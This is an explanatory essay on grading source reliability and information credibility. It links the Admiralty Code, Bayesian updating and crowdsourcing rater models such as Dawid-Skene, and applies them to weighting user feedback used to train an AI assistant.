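Codes that clash, such as A5, would be a weakness of the system if people couldn't interpret them consistently. In two small experiments published in 2023, a total of 57 analysts judged the same codes twice. Their two answers differed more for clashing codes than for matching ones such as A1 and E5, but the rule for scoring these differences may help explain the result. It tended to give lower errors to answers near the ends of the scale, and almost everyone puts A1 near the top and E5 near the bottom.

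The larger experiments switched to a scoring rule that mildly penalised extreme answers, and the advantage of matching codes disappeared. Analysts were most consistent on codes that partly matched, such as A3, and least consistent on codes that fully matched. When the researchers rescored the earlier data in the same way, the average error was 0.20 for partly matching codes, 0.23 for clashing codes and 0.30 for matching codes, where zero means perfect consistency.

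The new rule could have its own bias, so the fairest comparison is between C3, A5 and E1, which all tend to produce answers near the middle of the scale. In the rescored data, the error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Clashing grades may therefore make readers a little less consistent, but the evidence is too weak to be a strong argument against having two grades.

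### Problems in the definitions

Some of the confusion comes from the scales themselves, whose definitions Besombes and colleagues call imprecise and ambiguous. A grade of C, for example, describes a source whom officers have used occasionally and who deserves some confidence, which mixes up how good a record is with how long it is. A source with three correct reports out of three and one with 240 out of 400 could both get a C, although officers would learn much more about the first source than about the second from another correct report.

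A single letter also doesn't show which subjects a source knows about. The harbour clerk may be reliable about when ships leave but not about what their torpedoes can do, yet a technical report from the clerk would still carry a B. Besombes and colleagues make a related criticism, that the letter depends on a source's past performance and ignores the circumstances in which officers are using the source now. This problem is easier to fix than the others. For sources that officers use often, Samet suggested keeping separate records for different categories of information.

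A deeper fault is that the number scale measures two different things. Grade 1 depends on how many sources support a report, while grades 3 to 5 depend on whether it fits what officers already believe. Besombes and colleagues ask how an officer should grade a report that several sources support but that contradicts earlier information. Under the definitions, it should get both a 1 and a 5. They also point out that several sources can agree and still be wrong, so an officer who followed the definitions exactly could still give a false report the top grade.

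Both parts of the scale work against a lone source with surprising news. Without a second source the report can't get a 1, and because it conflicts with the target's usual behaviour it is likely to get a 4 or 5. The first true report of a surprise attack would look doubtful because it was unexpected, which is also why it would be valuable. Similarly, if a developer graded corrections by how well they fitted the model's existing answers, the first correction from a user who noticed that an assistant's medical advice was out of date would look doubtful.

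A better scale would directly rate how probable the claim is, and would treat agreement as one kind of evidence, alongside checks against sources such as a drug reference. When no check exists, the right grade may be a 6, although Samet worried that analysts could use F and 6 to avoid difficult evaluations.

Some researchers would replace the scales with categories that have clearer meanings. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) uses formal logic to sort messages into descriptive categories. One proposal of this kind has nine categories, which combine a rating of the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest with a rating of the content as true, indeterminate or false. Unlike the letter grades, this separates careless sources from dishonest ones, which may be wrong equally often but call for different treatment. Officers can give a careless source more guidance,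 but a dishonest one may be choosing what to lie about. However, a source's motives are harder to establish than its record of right and wrong reports, especially when the source is an anonymous account.

### One probability or two grades

Samet proposed a more radical change, replacing the two grades with a single number for how likely the report is to be true. The officer would weigh everything, including the source's record, other reports and the situation on the ground, and write, say, 70%. Ringel and colleagues had suggested in 1969 that such estimates might usefully replace the grades. Their evidence was thin, because it came from officers who agreed about how *useful* various messages were, and a message can be useful without being likely to be true.

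A single number is appealing because it gives readers what they need to know, and 70% leaves less room for interpretation than "fairly reliable" or "possibly true". It also fits how people use the grades. In the experiment with 74 analysts, their ratings of the information's accuracy predicted whether they would use it, for every code examined, and their ratings of its trustworthiness did not clearly improve the prediction. Of Samet's 37 captains, 21 preferred a single scale.

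A single overall probability can also prevent double counting. Suppose an officer grades a report 2 instead of 3 partly because the source is a B. A reader who raises the estimate again on seeing the B has counted the clerk's record twice. A reader given only the overall probability can't make this mistake, though the officer still needs some probability theory to combine the evidence properly.

Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting people to give probabilities that match reality, so that about 70% of the reports marked 70% turn out to be true. An officer can learn to do this only by finding out later which reports were true, and in intelligence work that may never happen. Samet's results are good evidence that the codes communicate badly, but neither his experiment nor the later ones compared the codes with percentages on real reports to see which led to better decisions.

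Keeping two grades helps most when something later turns out to be wrong. For example, two reports might both be rated 80%, one from the harbour clerk with nothing else to support it, and the other from a stranger but backed by good photographs. In June the officers learn that the enemy has controlled the clerk since March. The clerk's report now deserves little belief, but the stranger's is as good as before. If the files contain only the two percentages, nobody can tell which one to change without redoing the original work. If they instead record the source's identity and grade, and a separate assessment of the content, an officer can find every report that depended on the clerk since March and revise it.

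The same applies to training data. A developer may discover that one account has been sending false complaints for months, or that a trusted reviewer knew much less about heart drugs than about antibiotics. With separate records, the developer can recalculate the weights of the affected complaints and retrain on the corrected set. If each complaint had only a single weight, the developer would not be able to tell how much of that weight came from the person's reputation.

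Officers also need to assess the source and the report separately to keep the source's record accurate. If they judge the clerk's reports probable mainly because they come from the clerk, and then count those judgements as successes, the clerk's reputation will rise without anyone having checked a report. To update the clerk's letter grade, they need evidence about the content of the reports that does not depend on that grade.

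Samet's proposal partly meets these objections. He wanted officers to continue keeping a numerical record of each source's reliability and to revise it as results came in. They would use it to manage their sources, and as the best available estimate when nothing else was known about a report. Individual reports would no longer carry a letter. As he describes it, the system would not necessarily preserve a separate assessment of the content, which an officer would need after discovering that the clerk had been compromised.

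Besombes and colleagues' model could keep the parts of a rating separate and still produce a single number. Each report starts with a score equal to its source's reliability, between 0 and 1. An operator then judges how strongly each related report confirms or contradicts it, from +1 to −1, and a formula adjusts the score. A report with both support and opposition gets an intermediate score, and this removes the conflict between ratings 1 and 5. If the system stores the operator's judgements and the original reliability scores, it can recalculate everything when one of them changes.

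The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against showing readers a two-character code than against keeping separate records behind it. An intelligence officer could give a commander one probability and keep the source's letter grade, the evidence about the content and the reasoning in the file. In 1969 this would have meant extra work for people who had no time to fill in the existing grades. Software can easily store these details for every complaint, but only if the developer also keeps the link between a complaint and the account that sent it. Anthropic removes that link before it uses feedback.

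## How should a source's record and a claim's plausibility be combined?

The Admiralty Code gives a report a letter and a number but has no rule for turning them into one probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, supplies one. *From Unreliable Sources*, a critique of how intelligence services handle human sources, matches the two grades to the parts of that rule. Credibility is the prior, meaning the probability of the claim before the report arrives. Reliability determines how probable the report is if the claim is true. In terms of odds, the rule is

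$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a user complains that the 4 gram limit for paracetamol is wrong. A drug reference supports the limit, so the developer gives the complaint a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. This user judges both right and wrong answers correctly 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. The odds become 9 to 99, which is an 8.3% probability that the complaint is right.

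Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 answers like this one, 10 are wrong and 990 are right. The user objects to 9 of the wrong ones and 99 of the right ones, so only 9 of the 108 objections are correct. A developer who trained on these objections would teach the assistant a false correction eleven times out of twelve. But an answer the user objects to is about eight times as likely to be wrong as a typical answer of this kind, which may justify asking an expert to check it.

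*From Unreliable Sources* attributes some intelligence failures to considering only the source's record or only the claim's plausibility. Analysts believed trusted sources who described mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq, without asking how plausible the story was. In 1973, Israeli intelligence made the opposite mistake when it held to its expectations and ignored human sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack.

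### From a record to a likelihood ratio

The share of the user's past complaints that proved right depends partly on how plausible they were to begin with, so it is not the same as the 90% in this example. Suppose 90% of them proved right. If each had a prior of 50%, the likelihood ratio is 9. If the user mostly reported glaring errors, with priors of 80%, the odds rose only from 4 to 9, so the ratio is 2.25 and the paracetamol complaint's probability of being right rises to only 2.2%. If the user mostly caught subtle errors, with priors of 20%, the ratio is 36 and the probability rises to 27%.

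The same record can therefore justify very different amounts of trust. *From Unreliable Sources* relays a warning that intelligence analysts mix up two meanings of reliability. Some take it to mean the probability of the report given the claim, and others the probability of the claim given the report.

Users also choose when to complain. Suppose a pharmacist objects to 30% of the wrong doses she sees and to one correct dose in a thousand. Her complaint has a likelihood ratio of 300, so it would raise the probability that a dose is wrong from 1% to 75%. A complaint from someone who objects to 30% of all doses, right or wrong, has a ratio of 1 and provides no information. To tell these two users apart, a developer needs to know which correct doses they saw and didn't object to.

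A claim also becomes weaker evidence as it passes from person to person. *From Unreliable Sources* proposes multiplying the reliabilities of the links, so if a source preserves 90% of the information in a story that was 50% reliable, the result is 45% reliable. This works for the share of information that survives, but not for accuracy on a yes-or-no question, where two mistakes can cancel out. If a user repeats a pharmacist's verdict correctly 90% of the time, and the pharmacist is right 80% of the time, the user is right 74% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.8, compared with 4 for hearing from the pharmacist directly.

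### Counting the same trust twice

The calculation goes wrong if the credibility grade already includes trust in the source. Suppose the person who checks the paracetamol complaint sees the user's good record, works out 8.3%, and stores that as the claim's credibility. A program then takes the 8.3%, looks up the same record, and multiplies the odds by 9 again. This raises the probability to 45% without any new evidence, and counting the record a third time would raise it to 88%.

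The top credibility grade invites a similar error because it depends on a second source. *From Unreliable Sources* objects that a second source is new evidence, so it belongs in the likelihood ratio, not the prior. If a report from the ship's cook raises the harbour clerk's message to a 1, an analyst who then adds the cook's report as further support counts it twice.

The remedy is to fix the prior before looking at who sent the report, and to multiply by each piece of evidence once.

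### When the source's reliability is unknown

Developers rarely know how accurate a user is. Suppose a new account is equally likely to belong to someone who is right 90% of the time or to someone who guesses at random, and the claim in question has a 5% prior probability of being true. In 10,000 such cases, the account would report that the claim is true 3,200 times.

| | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
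|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate source | 225 | 475 | 700 |
| Guessing source | 125 | 2,375 | 2,500 |
| Total | 350 | 2,850 | 3,200 |

The claim is true in 350 of these cases, so its probability rises from 5% to 10.9%. The source is accurate in 700 of them, so the probability that it is accurate falls from 50% to 22%. The claim becomes more probable because accurate sources make it more often when it is true. The source becomes less likely to be accurate because accurate sources seldom say improbable things, while guessers do so half the time.

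The report also makes the two probabilities depend on each other. Before the report arrived, learning that the claim was true would not have changed the chance that the source is accurate. Afterwards, learning this would raise that chance to 64% (225 out of 350), and learning that the claim was false would lower it to 17%. NATO's instruction to judge the source and the information independently is therefore sound for the initial grades, but an officer can't revise one grade correctly without considering the other.

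A source's reliability and a claim's plausibility are sometimes not independent even at the start. If the harbour clerk reports that the enemy has not discovered him, the claim is about his own reliability, so the officer can't set a prior for one without the other.

### What does an unreliable source do?

The example assumed that a bad source guesses. Philosophers have studied this assumption in more detail, starting with Bovens and Hartmann in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, a reliable instrument always gives the right answer, while an unreliable one is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability *a* whether or not what it reports is true. The same mathematics applies to human sources.

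The model separates what a source reports from what the developer wants to know. A user may report that a program crashed, for instance, while the developer wants to know whether the assistant's code was faulty. Correct code can also crash on a badly configured computer. In Bovens and Hartmann's numerical example, the probability of the hypothesis, the source's reliability and *a* are all set to 50%, and the reported event happens 75% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 25% if it is false. A positive report then raises the probability of the hypothesis to 62.5%. If the source could observe directly whether the hypothesis was true, the report would raise it to 75%.

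One of their results is that a second report from the same source can lower confidence in a hypothesis that both reports support. Suppose faulty code crashes 20% of the time and correct code 5%, and that an unreliable user complains about 90% of programs whether or not they crash. If we start with even odds that the code is faulty and that the user is reliable, a first crash report raises the probability of a fault to 53.7%. A report that another program has crashed then lowers it to 51.1%, because the chance that the user is reliable has fallen from 50% to 12% after the first report and to 3% after the second.

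A rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson allows for sources that are worse than random. It represents a source's reliability as a spread of possible values from 0 to 1. A source at 0.5 is guessing, and one at 0.2 is wrong so often that its assertions are evidence against what it claims. If a source at 0.2 asserts a claim with a prior of 50%, the claim's probability falls to 20%, whereas Bovens and Hartmann's worst source would leave it at 50%.

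The Admiralty definition of an E, a source unworthy of any confidence, doesn't specify whether officers should ignore such a source or believe the opposite of what it reports. For user feedback, ignoring the source is the safer default. A developer should reverse a user's votes only after checking that they are consistently wrong. If the user is only guessing, treating the votes as evidence for the opposite would add false information.

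### Should a surprising claim cost a source trust?

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, when a source reports directly on a claim with prior probability *h*, a reliable source reports it as true with probability *h* and an unreliable one with probability *a*. The report therefore lowers trust in the source if *h* is smaller than *a* and raises it if *h* is larger. If the claim has a prior of 5% and the source is as likely to be reliable as not, trust falls from 50% to 9% when *a* is 50%, but rises to 83% when *a* is 1%.

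Trust in a report should depend on how easily someone could have made the claim without knowing anything. A careless user might well press thumbs-down on half of all answers, but few would write that a regulator had changed the limit for one patient group in a particular month. Such a detailed claim also has a low prior probability, but if people are even less likely to invent it than it is to be true, the user who reports it deserves more trust.

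Olsson's model has a fixed threshold instead. From the update rule that von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, reproduce, the change in a source's expected reliability works out as

$$\frac{(2h - 1) \times \text{Var}(\tau)}{P(\text{report})}$$

where Var(τ) measures how uncertain the source's reliability τ is. The change is negative whenever the prior is below 50%. That is reasonable for yes-or-no questions, but it is too harsh for open ones. Almost any precise statement, such as that two submarines left on Tuesday night, starts below 50%, so a source would lose trust simply for giving details.

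Because the formula includes variance, an implausible claim lowers a source's expected reliability more when that reliability is uncertain. Under one of the starting assumptions in von Sydow and colleagues' simulations, a newcomer has an expected reliability of 67%, but its actual reliability could be almost anything. One claim with a prior probability of 5% cuts the expected reliability to 52%. If the 67% were instead based on about 300 checked claims, the same claim would lower it by only 0.2 percentage points. A source's record should therefore include the number of checked claims as well as the success rate.

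Trusting an account less when it makes surprising claims is correct if the priors are correct, but they may be wrong because the developer's information could be out of date. Suppose the new account from the earlier example belongs to a pharmacist who finds three outdated answers in a week, and the developer gives each correction a prior of 5%. If nobody checks the corrections, the probability that the account is accurate falls from 50% to 22%, then 7%, then 2%. The probability of being right rises from 5% to 10.9% for the first correction, 7.0% for the second and 5.6% for the third. If the developer instead checks all three and finds them right, the probability that the account is accurate rises to 85%.

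Von Sydow and colleagues call these two approaches belief-based and outcome-based updating. They describe the belief-based results from earlier simulations as disastrous. In those simulations, isolated agents received ten pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question from a source of unknown quality. Agents who revised their trust in the source as they went were no more accurate in their beliefs than agents who kept it fixed, and slightly less accurate when the source was better than chance. Knowing beforehand how often such hypotheses were true gave the revisers a small advantage, but errors remained large over much of the range tested.

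Their own simulations put 50 agents in a network where they could also tell one another what they believed. Agents who revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but when the evidence was right only 66% of the time, agents with fixed trust later overtook them. Some of the groups that revised their trust had split into opposing camps, because an agent who distrusts the other side enough treats that side's reports as evidence for its own view.

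The simulated agents tracked belief and trust as two separate quantities and lost the link that each report creates between them, so the order in which evidence arrived could change their conclusions. The simulations therefore don't refute Bayes' rule. They also covered only a single yes-or-no question, whereas a developer sees one user's feedback on many questions and can check some of it.

Outcome-based updating avoids the feedback loop, but it needs a trustworthy outcome. Von Sydow and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, it assumes the final observation is 100% reliable, which even a drug reference is not. Bovens and Hartmann discuss a practical version, in which an instrument is calibrated on cases with known answers. For example, an archaeologist can test a dating technique on objects with dates carved into them. Such a case is an anchor, meaning that its right answer is known independently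 of the source. Bovens and Hartmann's simplest version uses only true statements, so an instrument that always gives a positive result would pass. Developers who test users need false statements as well, or they will give top grades to people who agree with everything.

A surprising, unchecked claim should therefore temporarily reduce the weight of its source's other unchecked claims, but the source's lasting record should change only after a check. *From Unreliable Sources* takes a stricter view of one kind of update, calling it a fallacy to revise sources' reliability because their reports agree or conflict. It warns that adversaries exploit this fallacy by supplying false reports that support one another.

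People seem to judge sources by what they say, though the evidence is mixed. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, had people rate sources from 0 to 10 before and after hearing them make a claim. Unexpected claims, such as that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, lowered the source's rating by an average of 1.1 points in the first experiment. In a replication, the drop was only 0.2 points and could easily have been chance. Expected claims raised the rating by about half a point both times.

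Other participants rated how convincing a claim was, then learned who had made it and rated it again. Reliable sources, such as a clinical nurse specialist, raised the ratings by about two points. Unreliable ones, such as a drug addict, lowered them by 0.7 points in the first experiment and 1.7 in the replication, which fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. But a drug addict who recommends valium has an obvious motive, and participants may have reacted to that rather than to a belief that such people are usually wrong. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch report that their experiment supports Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise trust after an unlikely claim.

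### Adding ranks instead of multiplying odds

*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* turns every Admiralty code into a final credibility score without using probabilities. The content's number sets the starting rank, and the source's letter adjusts it. An A improves the rank by three places, a B by two and a C by one. A D worsens it by one and an E by two, while an F leaves it unchanged. Scores stay between 1 (best) and 5 (worst). If the content is graded 6, the letter alone determines the score.

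| Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Moving a fixed number of ranks for each letter is a rough version of Bayes' rule, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. The method is simple enough to do by hand, and it uses the letter only once.

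The size of the steps is harder to defend. The logic is meant to reflect experiments, including those with Samet's captains, in which officers cared more about the content than the source. Yet it scores A5 as a 2 and E1 as a 3, which puts A5 ahead of E1 and reverses the captains' ranking. Bayes' rule can easily produce the captains' ranking. If a 5 means a prior of 5% and an A source is right 95% of the time, an A5 claim has a 50% chance of being true. If a 1 means a prior of 95% and an E source is right 20% of the time, an E1 claim has an 83% chance.

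The limits at 1 and 5 also discard information. An A4 report becomes a 1, the same as a report that separate sources have confirmed, although nobody has confirmed this one. If the source later proves to be an E, the officer can't recover the original 4 from the final 1. The paper acknowledges a similar loss in its example of a report that a country is building eight nuclear submarines, where situations that had different ranks end up tied after the officer grades the source D.

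The treatment of F is also questionable, because leaving the rank alone amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1, as if every newcomer were guessing. In the earlier example, the unknown account had an even chance of being accurate, and its report more than doubled the claim's probability. A new source should start with the average reliability of similar newcomers.

The logic has no rule for revising a source's letter grade, so a surprising claim doesn't lower it. This avoids the feedback loop in the simulations, but officers then need another procedure to learn from claims they later check.

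### How people learn from sources that lie

Even when people know exactly how reliable a source is, they don't weigh its reports as Bayes' rule requires. In two experiments in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, a paper in the journal *eLife*, participants repeatedly chose between two lotteries and tried to learn which paid out more often. They found out whether they had won only from feedback agents, which told the truth 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Participants knew each agent's rate.

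An agent who is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so participants should have ignored its feedback, but they learned from it anyway. They rightly learned more from credible agents, but they overreacted to the fully credible one, especially after feedback from an unreliable one. They also learned more from reports of wins than from reports of losses. A human reviewer may likewise give some weight to a complaint labelled "unreliable source" when it deserves none, an error that software avoids by multiplying the odds by 1.

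One peer reviewer objected that the paper compared people with rather simple Bayesian models but fitted several versions of its alternative learning models, each adjusted for a different bias. A Bayesian model with other starting beliefs or goals might explain the same behaviour. In response, the researchers called their benchmark "ideal" instead of "normative" and left more complex models to future work. The objection limits what the study shows about human reasoning in general. Even so, learning from random feedback was not good performance on this task, because that feedback contained no information about the lotteries.

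Another reviewer disputed the further finding that less credible feedback makes the preference for good news stronger. The result depended on dividing the gap between responses to good and bad news by their sum. Suppose the responses to good and bad news are 0.3 and 0.1 for an unreliable agent, and 0.9 and 0.7 for a reliable one. The gap is 0.2 for both, but dividing by the sum gives 0.5 for the unreliable agent and 0.125 for the reliable one. People who tend to repeat their last choice can also appear to respond more to good news. The reviewer suggested sometimes giving feedback without a choice, which would separate this tendency from a preference for good news.

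### What a system must store

A developer who stores only the latest figures for the source and the claim can't reliably revise both later. In the example with the new account, these figures are 22% and 10.9%. Suppose an expert then confirms the claim. If the developer starts from the stored 22% and credits the source with a correct report, the chance that the source is accurate rises to 34%, but the correct figure is 64%. The 34% is too low because it still includes a penalty for reporting something improbable, which no longer applies once the claim is confirmed.

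To get 64%, the developer has to go back to the 50% from before the report and replace the original 5% with the confirmed result. So the system must store the claim's prior and the source's reliability as they stood when the report arrived, along with the number of checked claims behind the reliability figure, the source's identity, and the evidence about the content. It also needs the results of later checks and some record of the answers that the source saw and did not dispute.

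With these records, checking one claim can also change the weight of claims that nobody has examined. Suppose the same account had sent a second correction with a prior of 5%. While both were unchecked, the second would have a 7.0% probability of being correct. Once the expert confirmed the first, that probability would rise to 14%, provided the developer could still tell that both came from the same account.

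## How do statistical models work out which raters to trust?

Bayes' rule needs a figure for how often each source is right. A developer can get one by checking a source's past claims, but this takes a lot of work, and most users have never had a claim checked. Statisticians can also estimate raters' reliability from their answers alone. Dawid and Skene developed a method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They designed it for patient records, where doctors' accounts of the same patient can conflict and nobody knows the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls their model a workhorse of crowdsourcing, which means collecting judgements from many people online.

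### From raters to answers

The model deals with items and labels. An item could be an assistant's answer to a medical question, and a rater could label it "correct" or "wrong". Each item has a true label that nobody observes. Each label has a base rate, which is the share of items for which it is the true one. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label for each possible truth. A pharmacist might have this one:

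| | Pharmacist says "correct" | Pharmacist says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 95% | 5% |
| Answer is wrong | 20% | 80% |

A rater objects to 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. Her objection is 16 times as likely when an answer is wrong as when it is correct (80% divided by 5%), but her approval is only 4.75 times as likely when an answer is correct as when it is wrong (95% divided by 20%). A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between these likelihood ratios.

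If the developer knows the base rates and the matrices, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the true label of item *i* is *k*:

$$q_i(k) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_j(k, y_{ij})}{\sum_{c} \pi_c \prod_{j} \theta_j(c, y_{ij})}$$

Here π_k is the base rate of label k, y_ij is the label that rater j gave item i, and θ_j(k, y_ij) is how often that rater gives that label when the true label is k. The products cover only the raters who labelled item i.

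Suppose a pharmacist rates both correct and wrong answers with 90% accuracy, two other users do so with 60% accuracy, and half of all answers are correct. The pharmacist rates an answer correct, and the other two rate it wrong. If the answer is correct, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. So the probability that the answer is correct is 0.144 out of 0.180, or 80%, even though the majority rejected it. It would take six users with 60% accuracy to outvote the pharmacist.

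In an example with biased raters from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, two of three raters choose a category that is right for 20% of items, and the model gives that category an 11% probability of being right. The probability would be 34% if all categories were equally common, so the raters' error patterns alone are enough to overturn the majority here.

With a confusion matrix, a model can also get information from raters' mistakes. In Passonneau and Carpenter's data, paid workers matched words in sentences to dictionary meanings. When one worker chose the first meaning of "help", the model often inferred that the sixth was right.

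### From answers back to raters

The developer doesn't know the matrices, but could estimate them from the true labels. The model gets around this by guessing the labels, estimating the raters from the guesses, and then using those estimates to improve the guesses. The formulas for the raters and base rates are

$$\theta_j(k,l) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_{ij}=l} q_i(k)}{\sum_{i} q_i(k)} \qquad\qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(k)$$

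where N is the number of items and the sums for θ_j cover only the items that rater j labelled. These are ordinary proportions, except that uncertain items count in part. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of a wrong one. If the pharmacist approved it, she gets credit for 0.8 of a correct approval and is charged with 0.2 of a mistaken one. The computer alternates between the two steps until the numbers stop changing, a procedure called expectation maximisation, or EM.

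Suppose the pharmacist and the two users from the worked case each judge 1,000 answers, and their votes fall exactly as their accuracies predict:

| Votes | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 340 |
| Pharmacist disagrees with both users | 180 |
| First user disagrees with the others | 240 |
| Second user disagrees with the others | 240 |

If the computer starts by treating the majority as right, it estimates the pharmacist's accuracy at 82% and each user's at 76%. For simplicity, this example uses one accuracy per rater and keeps the base rate at 50%. The next round gives 78% and 70%. The pharmacist's figure drops to about 77% before it starts to climb, and it takes hundreds of rounds to get within a point of the true 90%. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure", but Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) note in *Learning From Crowds* that EM can settle on a solution that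 is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. They suggest running it from several starting points.

The information about reliability comes from how often the raters agree. In the table, the pharmacist agrees with each user on 580 answers, while the users agree with each other on only 520. Let w be twice a rater's accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If two raters err independently, they agree with probability

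$$\frac{1 + w_1 w_2}{2}$$

The pharmacist's w times either user's is therefore 0.16, and the two users' w's multiply to 0.04. Multiplying the pharmacist's two products together and dividing by the users' product gives the square of her w, which is 0.64. Her w is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy 90%. The same calculation gives 60% for each user, and none of it requires anyone to check an answer. Real data would be less tidy, because two people who guess would agree on 500 answers, give or take about 16, so the users' 520 agreements are hard to tell from guessing.

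### When agreement misleads

The square root has two solutions, so the votes fit equally well if the pharmacist is right 10% of the time, the users are right 40% of the time, and every true label is reversed. No amount of data of this kind can show which solution is correct, so the model needs an assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual choices: every rater does at least as well as chance, raters do so on average, or one particular rater does. The last is the easiest to justify, because a developer can check one rater.

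The assumption that raters beat chance could fail for almost everyone on questions that involve flattery. If users pick the accurate answer only 40% of the time on such questions, a model that makes this assumption will estimate that they are right 60% of the time and classify the flattering answers as accurate.

The model also assumes that raters' errors are independent for a given correct answer. Suppose the two users relied on the same outdated leaflet and always gave the same verdict, but each was still right 60% of the time. The agreement formula would rate both users as 100% accurate and the pharmacist as 58%. Colluding accounts could deliberately produce the same pattern. Independence can also fail in harmless ways. Raykar and colleagues point out that nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, so their labels agree more on easy cases than the model expects.

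Shared errors make the model's confidence hard to interpret. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 workers. For the four words whose results they report in detail, the model gave one meaning a probability of at least 99% in 81% to 97% of sentences. It calculated these probabilities by multiplying many votes as if they were independent. The trained annotators often chose a different meaning, and there was no outside standard to show who was right. Passonneau and Carpenter say the margins of error should widen when difficult sentences lead workers to make the same mistakes.

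Measuring agreement also requires raters to label some of the same items. This is a serious obstacle for feedback from ordinary users, who mostly ask their own questions and see answers that nobody else sees, so there are usually no other votes to compare theirs with. The developer would have to show the same answer to several people, or group questions that are nearly identical.

Not every rater has to label every item. Raykar and colleagues tested their method on 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With 164 raters and ten votes per question, 94% of the possible votes were missing, yet the method beat majority voting. The advantage over majority voting shrinks when each item has very many votes. *Snorkel* (2017), a paper about building training data from imperfect labels, gives an upper limit on the error of a majority vote. If 100 independent raters with an average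 accuracy of 70% labelled every item, the majority would be wrong on at most 0.03% of them.

### Newcomers and known answers

Raters with few votes cause a different problem. Suppose other raters' votes make an answer 70% likely to be correct, and a new rater approves it. The model first estimates the new rater's accuracy at 70%, since that is the chance that this one vote was right. Including the vote makes the answer 84% likely to be correct, so the accuracy estimate also rises to 84%. Repeating the calculation raises it to 93% and eventually to 100%. If the new rater had rejected the answer, the estimate would have fallen to zero, and the model would have counted the rejection as support for the answer.

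With L possible labels, a full confusion matrix has L(L − 1) free numbers per rater, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets. If raters chose among the six Admiralty credibility grades, the full model would have to estimate 30 numbers for each rater, compared with one in the simplest version.

The usual remedy is to start every rater with some imaginary votes. If the developer gives each newcomer seven right votes and three wrong ones, the newcomer's estimated accuracy starts at 70%, and one real vote known to be right raises it to 73%. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes a related remedy, which pools some of the information about errors across raters. The model then treats a newcomer as an average rater until there is evidence otherwise.

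A developer who knows some of the true labels can hold them fixed as anchors while the model estimates everything else. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting point for a Dawid–Skene model whose two raters were language models. On a yes-or-no question, two raters' votes provide only three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns (two error rates for each rater and one base rate), so the anchors and initial assumptions have to supply the rest. Setting only the starting point constrains the model less than holding the labels fixed, because later rounds of estimation can move away from it.

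Anchors must be right, or at least have a known error rate. Walter and Irwig warn against treating a senior clinician as infallible when estimating other people's errors. If the senior is right 90% of the time, a junior is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 86% of yes-or-no cases. Judged against the senior, the junior would appear to be wrong 14% of the time instead of 5%.

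### Difficult items

As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, the model assumes that a rater's behaviour depends on an item only through its true label. So a pharmacist is as likely to miss an obvious overdose as a subtle drug interaction. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, drop this assumption in a model called GLAD. The probability that rater *i* labels item *j* correctly is

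$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i \beta_j}}$$

where α is the rater's ability and β, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. When β is close to zero, even an expert is guessing. A negative α describes someone who tends to give the wrong answer, and the model reverses that person's votes.

In one simulation, 50 raters labelled 1,000 images. Good raters were right on 95% of hard images and bad raters on 54%, while both were always right on easy ones. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. There were presumably 25 bad raters for each good one. The GLAD paper gives the reverse ratio, but with that many good raters, a majority would almost never be wrong.

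The gap comes from the weights. Half the images were easy, which raised a bad rater's overall accuracy to 77% and a good one's to 97.5%. Dawid–Skene therefore gives a good rater's vote about three times the weight of a bad rater's. On hard images, where the difference between raters matters, it should get about 18 times the weight.

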